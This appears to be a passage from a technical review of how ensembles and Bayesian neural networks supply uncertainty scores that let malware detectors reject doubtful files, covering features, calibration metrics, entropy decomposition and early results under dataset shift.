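# Uncertainty scores from ensembles and Bayesian networks as a reason to reject predictions in malware detection

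## What does it mean for a malware detector to reject a file as uncertain?

A malware detector examines a file, such as a phone app or a Windows program, and labels it malicious or benign. Many detectors learn to do this from files with known labels. A training algorithm adjusts a model until its output separates the malicious files from the benign ones. A static detector examines only the file's contents, while a dynamic detector runs the file in an isolated environment and records what it does, which takes longer.

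A malware detector ordinarily labels every file it receives. A detector with a reject option also computes an uncertainty score, and when the score is too high, it withholds the label and passes the file to a human analyst or a slower test. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) cites a count by the antivirus company Kaspersky of 815,735 new malicious installation packages for mobile devices in 2025. The few available analysts can't examine that many by hand, so rejection is useful only if the small number of files they receive includes a large share of the detector's mistakes. Researchers have proposed taking the score from a deep ensemble (several neural networks trained from different random starts) or from a Bayesian network, which treats its own weights as uncertain. Whether these scores identify the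 detector's mistakes has to be tested, and it depends first on what the detector computes.

### From a file to a probability

An Android app is an archive that contains compiled code and a manifest, where the developer declares what the app needs. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) extracted eight sets of text strings from each app. Four come from the manifest: the hardware and permissions the app requests, the names of its components, and the system messages it listens for. The other four come from the code: calls to functions that Android restricts, permissions the code actually uses, calls that often occur in malware, and network addresses. The collection of apps yielded about 545,000 different strings. Each app is represented by a vector with one position per string, and that position holds 1 if the app contains the string and 0 otherwise.

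The original Drebin detector gives every string a weight, adds up the weights of the strings in the app, and reports malware if the sum exceeds a threshold. It found 94% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, but its sum of weights is not a probability. Later detectors feed the same vector to a neural network. One of them, DeepDrebin, has two hidden layers of 200 units each in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2021). Its last step is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. That value is the predicted probability of malware, and the detector labels the file malicious if the probability is at least 0.5.

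Windows programs need different features. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) released eight groups of features from 1.1 million of these programs. Five groups come from parsing the file and cover general facts (such as its size), the headers, the functions it imports, the functions it exports, and the sections that hold its code and data. The other three are counts of byte values, counts of byte values paired with the local randomness of the bytes around them, and statistics about readable text. Function names aren't numbers and how many there are varies, so a fixed formula, called a hash, assigns each pair of library and function to one of 1,024 slots. Together, the eight groups form a vector of 2,351 numbers. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduced the current version, which has 2,568 numbers, with new entries for digital signatures and for the warnings that a malformed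 file triggers during parsing.

Both methods of turning a file into a vector discard information before the model runs. Herzog and colleagues, for instance, used a list of 10,000 Drebin features in their main comparison. If a new app contains a permission or network address outside that list, the vector omits it, so no uncertainty score computed from the vector can reflect it.

### What happens to one file

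Arp and colleagues give the example of an app that sends text messages to premium-rate numbers at the owner's expense. Its manifest requests the SEND_SMS permission and the telephone hardware, and its code calls a function that sends texts. The extraction step sets the vector positions for these features, and for the app's other known strings, to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network outputs 0.62. Since this exceeds 0.5, the label is "malicious", with a confidence of 0.62. If the operator accepts only labels with a confidence of at least 0.9, the detector rejects the app. If the output were 0.03 instead, the label would be "benign" with a confidence of 0.97, and the detector would accept it.

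Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write a classifier that can abstain as a pair (h, g), where h supplies a label and g supplies a confidence score. For a file x, the system outputs h(x) if g(x) is at least a threshold τ and abstains otherwise. The score can be based on the network's own probability, the entropy of the prediction (largest at a probability of 0.5), the disagreement among several networks, or the credibility that conformal methods compute from a set of comparison files. Coverage is the share of files that the detector labels, and raising τ lowers it.

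The cut-off between malicious and benign is set separately from the rejection rule, and the two can conflict. Anderson and Roth needed a cut-off of 0.871 on their baseline model's score to keep false positives under 0.1%. A file scoring 0.86 is then just below the cut-off, but a file scoring 0.5 has much higher entropy and so counts as far more uncertain. Rejection by entropy best suits a cut-off of 0.5, which Li and colleagues used.

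Commercial scanners already quarantine risky files until an analyst can look at them, and Herzog and colleagues modelled their simulation of a working detector on that practice. Their detector rejects uncertain files before issuing a label, and they set the rejection threshold according to how many files analysts can review. For a quota of 400 apps a month, they set each month's threshold at the 2,400th-highest uncertainty score of the preceding six months, which would have produced an average of 400 rejections a month. This requires no labelled data. In their data, the quota averaged 11.7% of the apps arriving each month, so a threshold that met it would leave coverage at about 88%. The threshold may miss that target, and if new files score higher than old ones, the analysts' queue grows.

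### Three ways for new files to differ

Dataset shift is any difference between the distribution of the training files and the distribution of the files a detector classifies in use. Li and colleagues distinguish three settings.

The test files may come from a different source than the training files. Li and colleagues trained on the Drebin collection, with 5,560 malicious apps and 42,333 benign ones, and tested on apps from the VirusShare repository, with 12,383 malicious and 340 benign. The two collections contain different kinds of malware, and malware makes up 12% of the first and 97% of the second.

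The files may also come from a later date than the training data. Shift that develops over time is called drift, and a drifted sample is a file that differs from the training data because software or malware has changed, not because someone altered it to fool this kind of detector. A few weeks of drift can be harmless. Joyce and colleagues trained a standard model (boosted decision trees) on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the next 12. A random malicious file scored higher than a random benign one with probability 0.9969. The model did worse on malware families absent from the training weeks, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.8992, compared with 0.9971 for the whole test set. Part of that drop is due to malware making up half of the whole test set but under 1% of the new-family set, since precision falls when malware is rarer, even if the model detects it equally well.

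Finally, an attacker may have altered the file on purpose. An evasion sample is malware that an attacker has changed so that a detector labels it benign, while keeping its function. For example, the attacker may add permissions the app never uses. Unlike drift, these changes target the detector, and the attacker can try one after another and keep those that work.

Real collections do not always fit neatly into these settings. EMBER2024 includes a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products detected at first. The same boosted trees ranked a file from this set above a benign file with probability 0.9542, worse than 0.9969. Some of these files may be designed to evade detection and others may just be new, but the labels do not distinguish the two.

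The way files are labeled also biases the tests, because it largely excludes the files that experts would find hardest to judge, which are natural candidates for rejection. Li and colleagues labeled an app malicious if at least four antivirus scanners flagged it and benign if none did, and discarded the 469 VirusShare apps in between. Joyce and colleagues also dropped files without a definite verdict. Anderson and Roth required more than 40 detections for the malicious label and called their dataset relatively easy.

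### Why a network can be confident about an unfamiliar file

A network can output a score near 0 or 1 for a file unlike any in its training set. The score depends on which side of a learned boundary the file falls and how far it is from that boundary, and an unfamiliar file can be far away. Training does not push the score toward 0.5 for such files.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, made this precise for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network cuts the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region its outputs are a linear function, f(z) = Vz + a. Start from the origin and move outwards in a direction x, so that the input is αx with α growing. Past some point the path stays inside one region for good.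 From there on, the difference between the outputs for classes k and j is

α(V_k − V_j)·x + (a_k − a_j),

which grows in proportion to α unless the two rows of V agree along x. The final step turns differences into probabilities exponentially. In a detector with a sigmoid output, z = 2 gives a probability of 0.88, z = 5 gives 0.993, and z = 10 gives 0.99995. So for almost every direction there is a distance beyond which the confidence exceeds any level one cares to name, and a reject option based on that confidence accepts the file.

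The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. It does not strictly cover Drebin vectors, which contain only zeros and ones, and Hein and colleagues make the same reservation about images, whose pixel values are bounded. EMBER features such as file size have no upper limit. For Android, the better evidence is experimental. Li and colleagues trained four ReLU networks on Drebin and found that the unmodified versions returned an entropy of zero on many VirusShare apps, meaning a probability of 0 or 1 to within rounding. Not all classifiers are overconfident in this way. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training points, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data.

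### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two senses. It is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the files scored 0.8 are malware. It ranks well if files the detector labels wrongly get lower confidence than files it labels correctly. Rejection by threshold uses only the ranking, so any rescaling that preserves the order of the files, such as temperature scaling of a single network's output, leaves the same files rejected at a given coverage.

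Two common measures evaluate the detector's probabilities directly. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p over the test files, where p is the probability the detector gave to the true label. A file contributes 0.01 if p is 0.99 and 4.6 if p is 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the average most. NLL also improves with accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the files into bins by stated probability and averages the gap between each bin's mean probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of files in the bin. Li and colleagues compare the probability of malware with the fraction of malware, while *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compares confidence in the chosen label with accuracy.

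Averaging within a bin can hide large gaps between confidence and accuracy. Ding and colleagues tested an image classifier whose confidence and accuracy differed by only 0.02 in the bin from 0.9 to 1, even though its accuracy was 50% for images with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.91. Most images in the bin had a confidence above 0.98, so they largely determined the bin's averages.

For ranking, the basic tool is the risk-coverage curve. Sort the files from most to least confident, accept them one at a time, and plot the error rate among the accepted files against coverage. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, summarised the curve by its average height over all coverages, the AURC. Even a perfect score cannot bring this to zero, because at full coverage the detector must accept its errors. They therefore subtracted the AURC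 of an oracle that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. For n files and an error rate r, the oracle's area is

(1/n) · Σ i / (n(1 − r) + i), summed over i = 1, …, rn.

The difference is the excess area, E-AURC, and lower is better. A simpler measure is failure AUROC, the probability that a file the detector misclassified gets a higher uncertainty score than one it classified correctly. Random scores would give 0.5.

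Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated without ranking correct labels above mistakes. Suppose a detector labels five files malicious and five benign, makes one mistake in each group, and gives every label a confidence of 0.8, its overall accuracy. The malware probability is then 0.8 for the five files labeled malicious, four of which are malware, and 0.2 for the five labeled benign, one of which is malware. Calibration is perfect by either definition, and ECE is 0. But because every label has the same confidence, any threshold either accepts all ten files or rejects all ten, and none separates the two mistakes from the correct labels. With ties counted as averages, the error rate is 0.2 at every coverage, so AURC is 0.2. The oracle's area is (1/9 + 2/10)/10 = 0.031, which leaves an E-AURC of 0.169.

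The table keeps the ten labels fixed and changes only the confidence, with each distinct probability as its own bin for ECE.

| Confidence in the ten labels | ECE | NLL | Failure AUROC | E-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.169 |
| 1.0 for the eight correct, 0.9 for both errors | 0.18 | 0.46 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 for one error, 0.85 for the eight correct, 0.6 for the other error | 0.275 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.272 |

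The second row adapts a case from Ding and colleagues. A confidence of 0.9 in a wrong label is badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.95 rejects exactly the two errors. (They give the ECE of such a score as 0.9. That is the gap among the wrong predictions alone; the average comes near it only if almost every prediction is wrong.)

In the third row, failure AUROC is the same as for the useless constant score, but E-AURC is much worse. One error now has the highest confidence of all ten files, so it stays among the accepted files at every coverage. An error ranked first adds 0.293 to AURC, compared with 0.01 for an error ranked last. Herzog and colleagues prefer E-AURC because it penalizes confident errors more heavily, and those errors never reach an analyst.

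AUROC and E-AURC are both unreliable for comparing detectors of different accuracy. Ding and colleagues turned the 300 least confident correct answers of their image classifier, out of 10,000 test images, into errors. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.3%, but AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981 because the new errors had lower confidence than every remaining correct answer. AURC rightly got worse, rising from 0.0044 to 0.0061. E-AURC subtracts the oracle's area from AURC, and with Geifman and colleagues' approximation of that area, r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), it improved slightly, from 0.0033 to 0.0030. A low E-AURC is therefore hard to interpret without the detector's error rate.

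### What a useful score has to do

Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap between a real rejection rule and an oracle, which would reject wrong predictions first, to several sources. They separate ranking error from the loss caused by distribution shift. A score that ranks errors well on files resembling the training set may not do so on newer files or files from other sources.

The uncertainty score must rise when files differ from the training data, or the detector will keep labelling unfamiliar files instead of rejecting them. It must also be higher for the files that the detector gets wrong. The detector may label many new files correctly, so a score that is high for all new files would fill the analysts' queue without removing many mistakes. Finally, it must be hard for an attacker to keep the score low. Someone who can alter a file until its label changes may also be able to keep altering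 it until the detector is confident in the wrong label.

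## How do ensembles and Bayesian networks measure uncertainty?

A single network can be confident about an unfamiliar file, so ensembles and Bayesian networks compare the network's outputs under several settings of its weights. Many settings fit the training files about equally well. They give similar outputs on familiar files, but training does little to make their outputs match on unfamiliar ones, so the spread of the outputs can serve as an uncertainty score. The methods differ mainly in how they find the settings.

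### The posterior over weights

Write θ for all of a network's weights and D for the training files with their labels. A prior p(θ) gives the plausibility of each setting before training, and it usually favours small weights. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data into a posterior:

p(θ | D) = p(θ) · Π p(yₙ | xₙ, θ) / p(D).

The product is large when the setting θ gives high probability to the true label yₙ of each training file xₙ. To classify a new file x, a Bayesian detector averages the predictions of all possible settings, weighted by their posterior probability:

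p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) point out in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* that this average is equivalent to an ensemble of infinitely many networks. Ordinary training instead looks for the single setting of the weights that makes the posterior as high as possible. With a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior, this means fitting the labels while penalising large weights, a common technique called weight decay.

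Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a useful network. The posterior's denominator, p(D), is itself an integral over every possible setting of the weights. For DeepDrebin, the Android detector with two hidden layers of 200 units, that means about two million dimensions if the input has 10,000 features. Exact formulas exist only for special pairings of prior and model, and Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, note that deep networks are not among them. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability, can work given enough computing time. But its common versions need gradients over the whole dataset at every step, and practical malware datasets are terabytes in size.

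LUNA, an Android malware detector from 2017, used a much smaller model: Bayesian logistic regression, which has one weight per feature. Backes and Nauman applied it to the Drebin collection and added output classes for uncertain decisions. Nguyen and colleagues cite LUNA as an exception in a literature that had otherwise neglected uncertainty. Work on deep detectors has either approximated the posterior or used ensembles that don't use one.

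### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. For each training input, it sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one unit. Dropout is normally turned off at prediction time. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on, run the same input through the network T times with different units off, and average the T outputs.

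In an invented example, two hidden units contribute +4 and −1.5 to the last step of a detector for one file. The sigmoid turns their sum, 2.5, into a malware probability of 0.92. Without the first unit the probability is 0.18, and without the second it is 0.98 (ignoring the rescaling that compensates for missing units). For another file, ten units contribute 0.25 each. The probability is again 0.92, but losing any one unit lowers it only to 0.90. A single pass cannot distinguish the two files, but repeated passes with dropout show that the first file's label depends on one unit.

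Gal and Ghahramani also interpreted the procedure in Bayesian terms. Each weight matrix becomes W = M · diag(z), where M is learned in training and each entry of z is randomly 0 or 1. The random zeros define a distribution q(θ) over the weights. Gal and Ghahramani showed that dropout training with weight decay approximately minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between q and the posterior p of a related model, a deep Gaussian process. KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q/p) under q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

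The method adds no weights and works on any network already trained with dropout. It needs T passes per file, which can run in parallel. Nguyen and colleagues used 16 passes and a dropout rate of 0.1 on MalConv, a network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs. *Bayesian Learned Models Can Detect Adversarial Malware For Free* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used 10 passes and a rate of 0.5. The designer chooses the rate, and a higher rate tends to make the passes differ more on both familiar and unfamiliar files, so a rejection threshold set at one rate does not carry over to another.

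### Variational Bayesian networks

A variational Bayesian network approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution q(θ), and training adjusts q to bring it close. Measuring the distance seems to require the very posterior that nobody can compute. The following identity gets around this:

log p(D) = { E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ p(θ)) } + KL(q ‖ p(θ | D)).

Here E_q is an average over settings drawn from q. The left side does not depend on q, so any change to q that raises the part in braces lowers the last term, the distance to the posterior, by the same amount. The part in braces contains only the prior, the network's predictions and q, all of which a computer can evaluate or sample. Since a KL divergence is never negative, this part can never exceed log p(D). Because p(D) is known as the evidence, the part in braces is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Its first term increases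 as q gives more probability to settings that fit the labels, while its second term lowers the ELBO as q moves away from the prior.

Blundell and colleagues gave each weight its own Gaussian distribution, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random number ε from a standard normal distribution for every weight.
2. Set each weight to μ + σε and run the network on a batch of training examples.
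3. Compute the usual gradients by backpropagation, and use them to update μ and σ.

To keep σ positive, the algorithm stores a number ρ and sets σ = log(1 + e^ρ). The network learns two numbers per weight, while an ordinary network learns one. When training uses M batches, the loss for each batch can include 1/M of the penalty for moving away from the prior. At prediction time, the detector draws several complete sets of weights and runs the file through the network once with each set.

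In an Android detector, this should produce uncertainty where training data are scarce. If thousands of training apps contain a string, they constrain the weights attached to it, and σ shrinks. The weights for a string found in only a handful of apps stay close to their broad prior, so an app with many such strings gets different outputs from one draw of the weights to the next.

The main weakness is that q, a product of independent Gaussians, has a single peak, whereas the posterior of a neural network has many. KL(q‖p) is very large when q puts probability where the posterior has almost none, as it would if q stretched across two peaks and covered the poor settings between them. So q tends to settle around one peak. Gal and Ghahramani also objected that these networks have twice the parameters and take longer to train, without improving on existing techniques.

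### Stein variational gradient descent

Liu and Wang (2016), in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, replaced the bell-shaped q with a set of n complete weight settings, which they call particles. In a malware detector, each particle is a whole network. All n train together, and every step moves network i by

(step size / n) · Σⱼ [ k(θⱼ, θᵢ) ∇ log p(θⱼ | D) + ∇k(θⱼ, θᵢ) ],

where the second gradient is taken with respect to θⱼ. The kernel k measures how close two networks are in weight space, for instance k = exp(−‖θⱼ − θᵢ‖²/h). The unknown p(D) causes no trouble here, because it is a constant and disappears when one takes the gradient of the logarithm.

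The first term in the brackets moves the networks towards settings with high posterior probability, as ordinary training does, except that each network also follows its neighbours' gradients. The second, repulsive term equals (2/h)(θᵢ − θⱼ)k(θⱼ, θᵢ) with the kernel above, and it pushes network i away from network j. The push fades once the networks are far apart. Liu and Wang note that without the repulsive term, the networks would all collapse into local peaks of the posterior. With a single network, the method reduces to ordinary training.

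Doan and colleagues trained ten networks this way, with an extra constant that sets how much weight repulsion gets relative to fitting the labels. The architecture stays the same, but training has to update all ten networks together and compare every pair at every step. Liu and Wang expect the comparisons to take little computation compared with the gradients.

Distance in weight space is an imperfect measure of disagreement, however. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the network's weights but not its output for any file. Repulsion between weights can therefore separate two networks without making their predictions differ. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) mentions work by D'Angelo and Fortuin that also applies repulsion to the networks' outputs, which addresses this problem more directly.

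### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble trains the same network several times, each time from new random weights and with the training files in a new random order, and averages the outputs. It uses neither the approximate posterior nor the repulsion. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed this as a non-Bayesian alternative. The idea came from the bootstrap, which gives each model a different random resample of the data. But Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, report that random starts are enough in practice and that resampling can hurt, for example in small ensembles. Li and colleagues also built a weighted version for Android, in which the members' weights are non-negative and sum to one.

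Each ensemble member must be trained separately in full, and the detector must store all the members and run every file through each one. Doan and colleagues compared the methods on about 152,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, using ten samples or members for each method. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall on unaltered apps.

| Method | Weights stored, relative to one network | Passes per file | F1 |
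|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 94.5% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 10 | 93.5% |
| Variational Bayesian network | about 2 | 10 | 93.4% |
| Stein variational gradient descent | 10 | 10 | 93.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 10 | 94.8% |

Only the ensemble improved on the single network's F1. All three approximations to the posterior scored about one point lower, although the title of their paper describes detection as "for free".

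Models other than neural networks can also form ensembles. Nguyen and colleagues trained 16 models of boosted decision trees on EMBER features, changing only the random seed. The ensemble needs several whole models because each new tree within a model corrects the sum of the earlier trees, so the trees don't make independent predictions. Averaging the 16 models raised accuracy only from 93.88% to 93.98%. Nguyen and colleagues also tested ensembles of five on SOREL-20M, a collection of 20 million Windows files from the security company Sophos. Accuracy rose from 98.56% to 98.81% with neural networks and from 85.47% to 86.10% with boosted trees. The improvement was larger at very low false-positive rates. Across their models, the area under the part of the detection curve with false-positive rates up to 0.1% grew by a median of 11%. They chose five members partly because an earlier study had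 found that larger ensembles add little to the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

### Why random restarts may disagree more

Dropout and variational networks sample around one solution, while an ensemble contains several solutions. Fort and colleagues tested whether this difference matters, using image classifiers. They made variants of a trained network using dropout, two kinds of Gaussian noise fitted to the last stretch of training, and steps in random directions through weight space. They then measured the share of images that each variant labelled differently from the original, and divided it by the variant's error rate because inaccurate networks disagree more anyway.

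The variants made predictions similar to the original network's, even when their weights had moved far from the original weights. Networks trained from new random starts combined accuracy and disagreement better than any of the four kinds of variant. This advantage was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful networks.

In the usual explanation, training is a descent through a landscape whose height is the training loss. Runs from different random starting weights end in different basins, and the straight line between two of them crosses a region of high loss, though curved low-loss paths can connect them. The basin a network ends in is determined early in training. *How Good is a Single Basin?* cites earlier work showing that runs that share the first part of training and then see the data in different orders can end up with no such high-loss region between them. An ensemble that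 branches from one partly trained network may therefore lose much of its diversity.

It is unclear how far this carries over to malware. Fort and colleagues used convolutional networks on photographs, whereas DeepDrebin assigns one of two labels to a list of strings. The gap they found also shrank on easier problems, so it may be smaller for detectors that already label 98% of test files correctly. Restarts also learn from the same files and labels and receive the same feature vector, so whatever misleads one may mislead them all.

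### Splitting the entropy

Suppose T models give malware probabilities p₁, …, p_T for one file, and let p̄ be their average. In bits, the entropy of a prediction p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. Predictive entropy is H(p̄), the entropy of the averaged prediction, and measures total uncertainty. Expected entropy is the average of H(p₁), …, H(p_T). It estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or overlap in the data and which more training files would not remove. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

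mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ).

It estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of similar training data. To see why this difference measures disagreement, write pₜ(y) for the probability that model t gives to label y and p̄(y) for the average. Because p̄(y) is the mean of the pₜ(y), the entropy of the average can be written as

H(p̄) = −(1/T) Σₜ Σ_y pₜ(y) log₂ p̄(y).

Subtracting the expected entropy leaves

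(1/T) Σₜ Σ_y pₜ(y) log₂ [pₜ(y) / p̄(y)],

the average KL divergence from each model's prediction to the ensemble's. So mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when all the models give the same probability. A single network always has zero, which is why it can supply an entropy score but no score for disagreement. Doan and colleagues describe the same quantity as the information that the file's true label would provide about the network's weights. If training has already fixed the weights that matter for this file, the label would add little.

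Three cases with four models show how the scores behave.

| Malware probabilities from the four models | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 (the file is malicious) | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the first case, every model gives the file similar probabilities of being malicious and benign, perhaps because malicious and benign training apps share its features. In the second, each model gives one class nearly all the probability, but the models disagree about which class, and training on labelled examples of similar files could resolve the disagreement. Predictive entropy is 1 in both cases, so a detector that uses it to reject predictions would reject both files. A detector that uses mutual information would reject only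 the second.

The third file is malware that all four models confidently label benign, and both scores are low. No other formula based on these four outputs would help, because a harmless app with the same outputs would get the same score. Detecting such a mistake takes at least one model that doesn't make it. If one of the four had output 0.99, the average would be 0.26 and the label still "benign", but mutual information would rise to 0.74 and the file would probably go to an analyst.

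The two parts only estimate the two kinds of uncertainty. For example, mutual information can be near zero for an app unlike anything in the training data if everything new about the app lies in strings outside the feature list.

Nguyen and colleagues also used the split to improve detection without rejecting any files. In their simplest version, they added multiples of mutual information and expected entropy to each file's malware score, and chose the two multipliers on validation files to catch the most malware at a given false-positive rate. At a target rate of 0.1%, this raised the share of malware caught in the SOREL-20M test set from 94.4% to 94.7% for five neural networks, and from 52.6% to 53.2% for five boosted-tree models. The boosted trees' actual false-positive rate also fell, from 0.149% to 0.109%. The gains in detection are small, but they require no outputs beyond those the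 ensemble already produces.

### Prior Networks

Running ten networks on every file takes a lot of computation, and a Prior Network is designed to obtain the same split from a single pass. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) describes a network that outputs a distribution over predictions, like a summary of a large ensemble's answers. For malware detection, the network outputs two positive numbers, α₁ for malicious and α₂ for benign, which define a Dirichlet distribution over the malware probability with mean α₁/(α₁ + α₂). The distribution clusters more tightly around its mean as the sum α₁ + α₂, called the precision, increases.

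The outputs (50, 50) and (1, 1) both have a mean of 0.5. The first describes an imaginary ensemble whose members all give probabilities near 0.5. The second is flat, so every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Both have a predictive entropy of 1 bit. Expected entropy, which has an exact formula for a Dirichlet distribution, is 0.99 bits for the first and 0.72 for the second, so their mutual information is 0.01 and 0.28 bits. Even the flat output has much lower mutual information than the 0.92 bits of the ensemble split two against two, so a threshold chosen for one method would be wrong for the other.

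Ordinary training cannot teach a network when to output (50, 50) and when (1, 1). Its loss depends only on the mean, and multiplying both numbers by the same factor leaves the mean unchanged. The designer must therefore supply targets for the precision. In Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, the loss has two parts:

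L = KL[predicted ‖ sharp target for the true class] + λ · KL[predicted ‖ flat target].

The first part of the loss applies to ordinary training files, and the second, weighted by λ, applies to examples of unfamiliar files. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) is named for this order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. The flat target is a natural choice because it has the highest entropy of any Dirichlet distribution, as *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) notes. Only the second part of the loss trains the network to produce a flat output.

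*Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey of these methods, identifies the key challenge as combining accurate classification with the intended behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. For malware, the first difficulty is finding such inputs for training, since they should resemble threats that don't exist yet. Yumlembam and colleagues made substitutes with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to look for the smallest change to a feature vector that makes a trained network mislabel it. Such vectors lie close to the boundary between the two labels. A new malware family, or a program compressed by an unusual tool, may lie far from it, in a region where the Prior Network was given no flat targets in training. The attack also changes feature values directly, so some of its vectors may not match any working program. Under dataset shift, their ensemble did better than the Prior Network,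 and they suspect the substitutes were the main reason.

### Disagreement among language-model analyses

Karbab (2026), in *Quantifiable Uncertainty*, measures disagreement among repeated analyses by a language model. The system, MAGMA, disassembles and decompiles a Windows program, selects its most complex functions, and retrieves similar functions from a labelled database. It gives this material to Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) five times, with random sampling, and uses the entropy of the five verdicts as the uncertainty score. On a held-out fifth of about 41,000 files, MAGMA reached an accuracy of 98.4%. The score averaged 0.12 to 0.14 for correct labels and 0.82 to 0.86 for wrong ones, and a threshold of 0.80 sent 4.2% of the files to analysts. With only two runs, the scores for correct and wrong labels overlapped too much to be useful. MAGMA took about 42 seconds per file, compared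 with 0.3 seconds for MalConv, and Karbab proposes it as a second check on doubtful files.

Since each verdict is either "malicious" or "benign", its own entropy is zero, so the mutual information of the five runs equals the entropy of their votes. Five votes can give only three scores: 0 if they are unanimous, 0.72 for four against one, and 0.97 for three against two. A threshold of 0.80 therefore rejects only three-to-two splits. The five runs share one model and one set of retrieved functions, which makes them more like dropout passes than random restarts. If the retrieved functions lead all five runs to the same wrong verdict, the score is 0 and MAGMA accepts the wrong label.

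## Does uncertainty rise on files from new sources and later years?

Training an ensemble or a Bayesian network does not ensure that its uncertainty rises on unfamiliar files, so researchers have to test whether it does on files from new sources and later years.

### Earlier tests on images and advertisements

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared these methods on photographs distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. As the distortion increased, accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty scores got worse for every method. Better calibration on ordinary test images did not usually carry over to distorted ones.

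Ensembles of ten networks did best on distorted photographs, and ensembles of five gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under medium and strong distortion, so size alone does not explain the advantage. On MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits, the variational Bayesian network had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images but the best probabilities under heavy shift. Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get working on larger datasets.

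One of the tests by Ovadia and colleagues is closer to malware detection. They trained a network to predict clicks on online advertisements from 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, and hashed the categories into a fixed number of slots, much as EMBER does with function names. To imitate categories that appear and disappear over time, they replaced each category with a random one at a fixed probability. The ensemble did best at most levels of shift, but dropout had a better Brier score (the average squared difference between probability and outcome) once more than 60% of the categories were random. The variational network did so badly that they left it out of the plots. Random replacement is a crude model of drift in apps because real changes come in groups, for example when a new version of Android introduces functions that many developers adopt at once.

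### Twenty-four detectors for Android apps

Li and colleagues brought this comparison to malware. They rebuilt four Android detectors, which read different parts of an app:

- DeepDrebin reads the list of Drebin strings.
- MultimodalNN has five subnetworks, for manifest entries, text strings, system functions and two kinds of machine instructions. A further network combines their outputs.
- DeepDroid reads the app's instructions in order, up to 700,000 of them, with a convolutional network.
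- Droidetec reads sequences of calls to system functions, up to 100,000 calls, with a recurrent network.

Each detector had six versions, for 24 combinations in total: unmodified, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational, deep ensemble and weighted ensemble. The dropout and variational versions averaged ten predictions per app, and the ensembles had ten members. In Droidetec only the last layer was variational, because the method works poorly in recurrent networks.

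Li and colleagues first trained on 60% of the Drebin collection, used 20% for validation and tested on the rest. With no shift between the training and test data, the treatments differed little in accuracy, and all 24 combinations scored above 98%. For DeepDrebin, the single network reached 99.28% and the ensemble 99.37%, a difference of about nine apps out of roughly 9,600. The probabilities improved more than the accuracy did. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) fell from 0.100 for the single network to 0.063 with the ensemble, 0.054 with the variational version and 0.033 with dropout.

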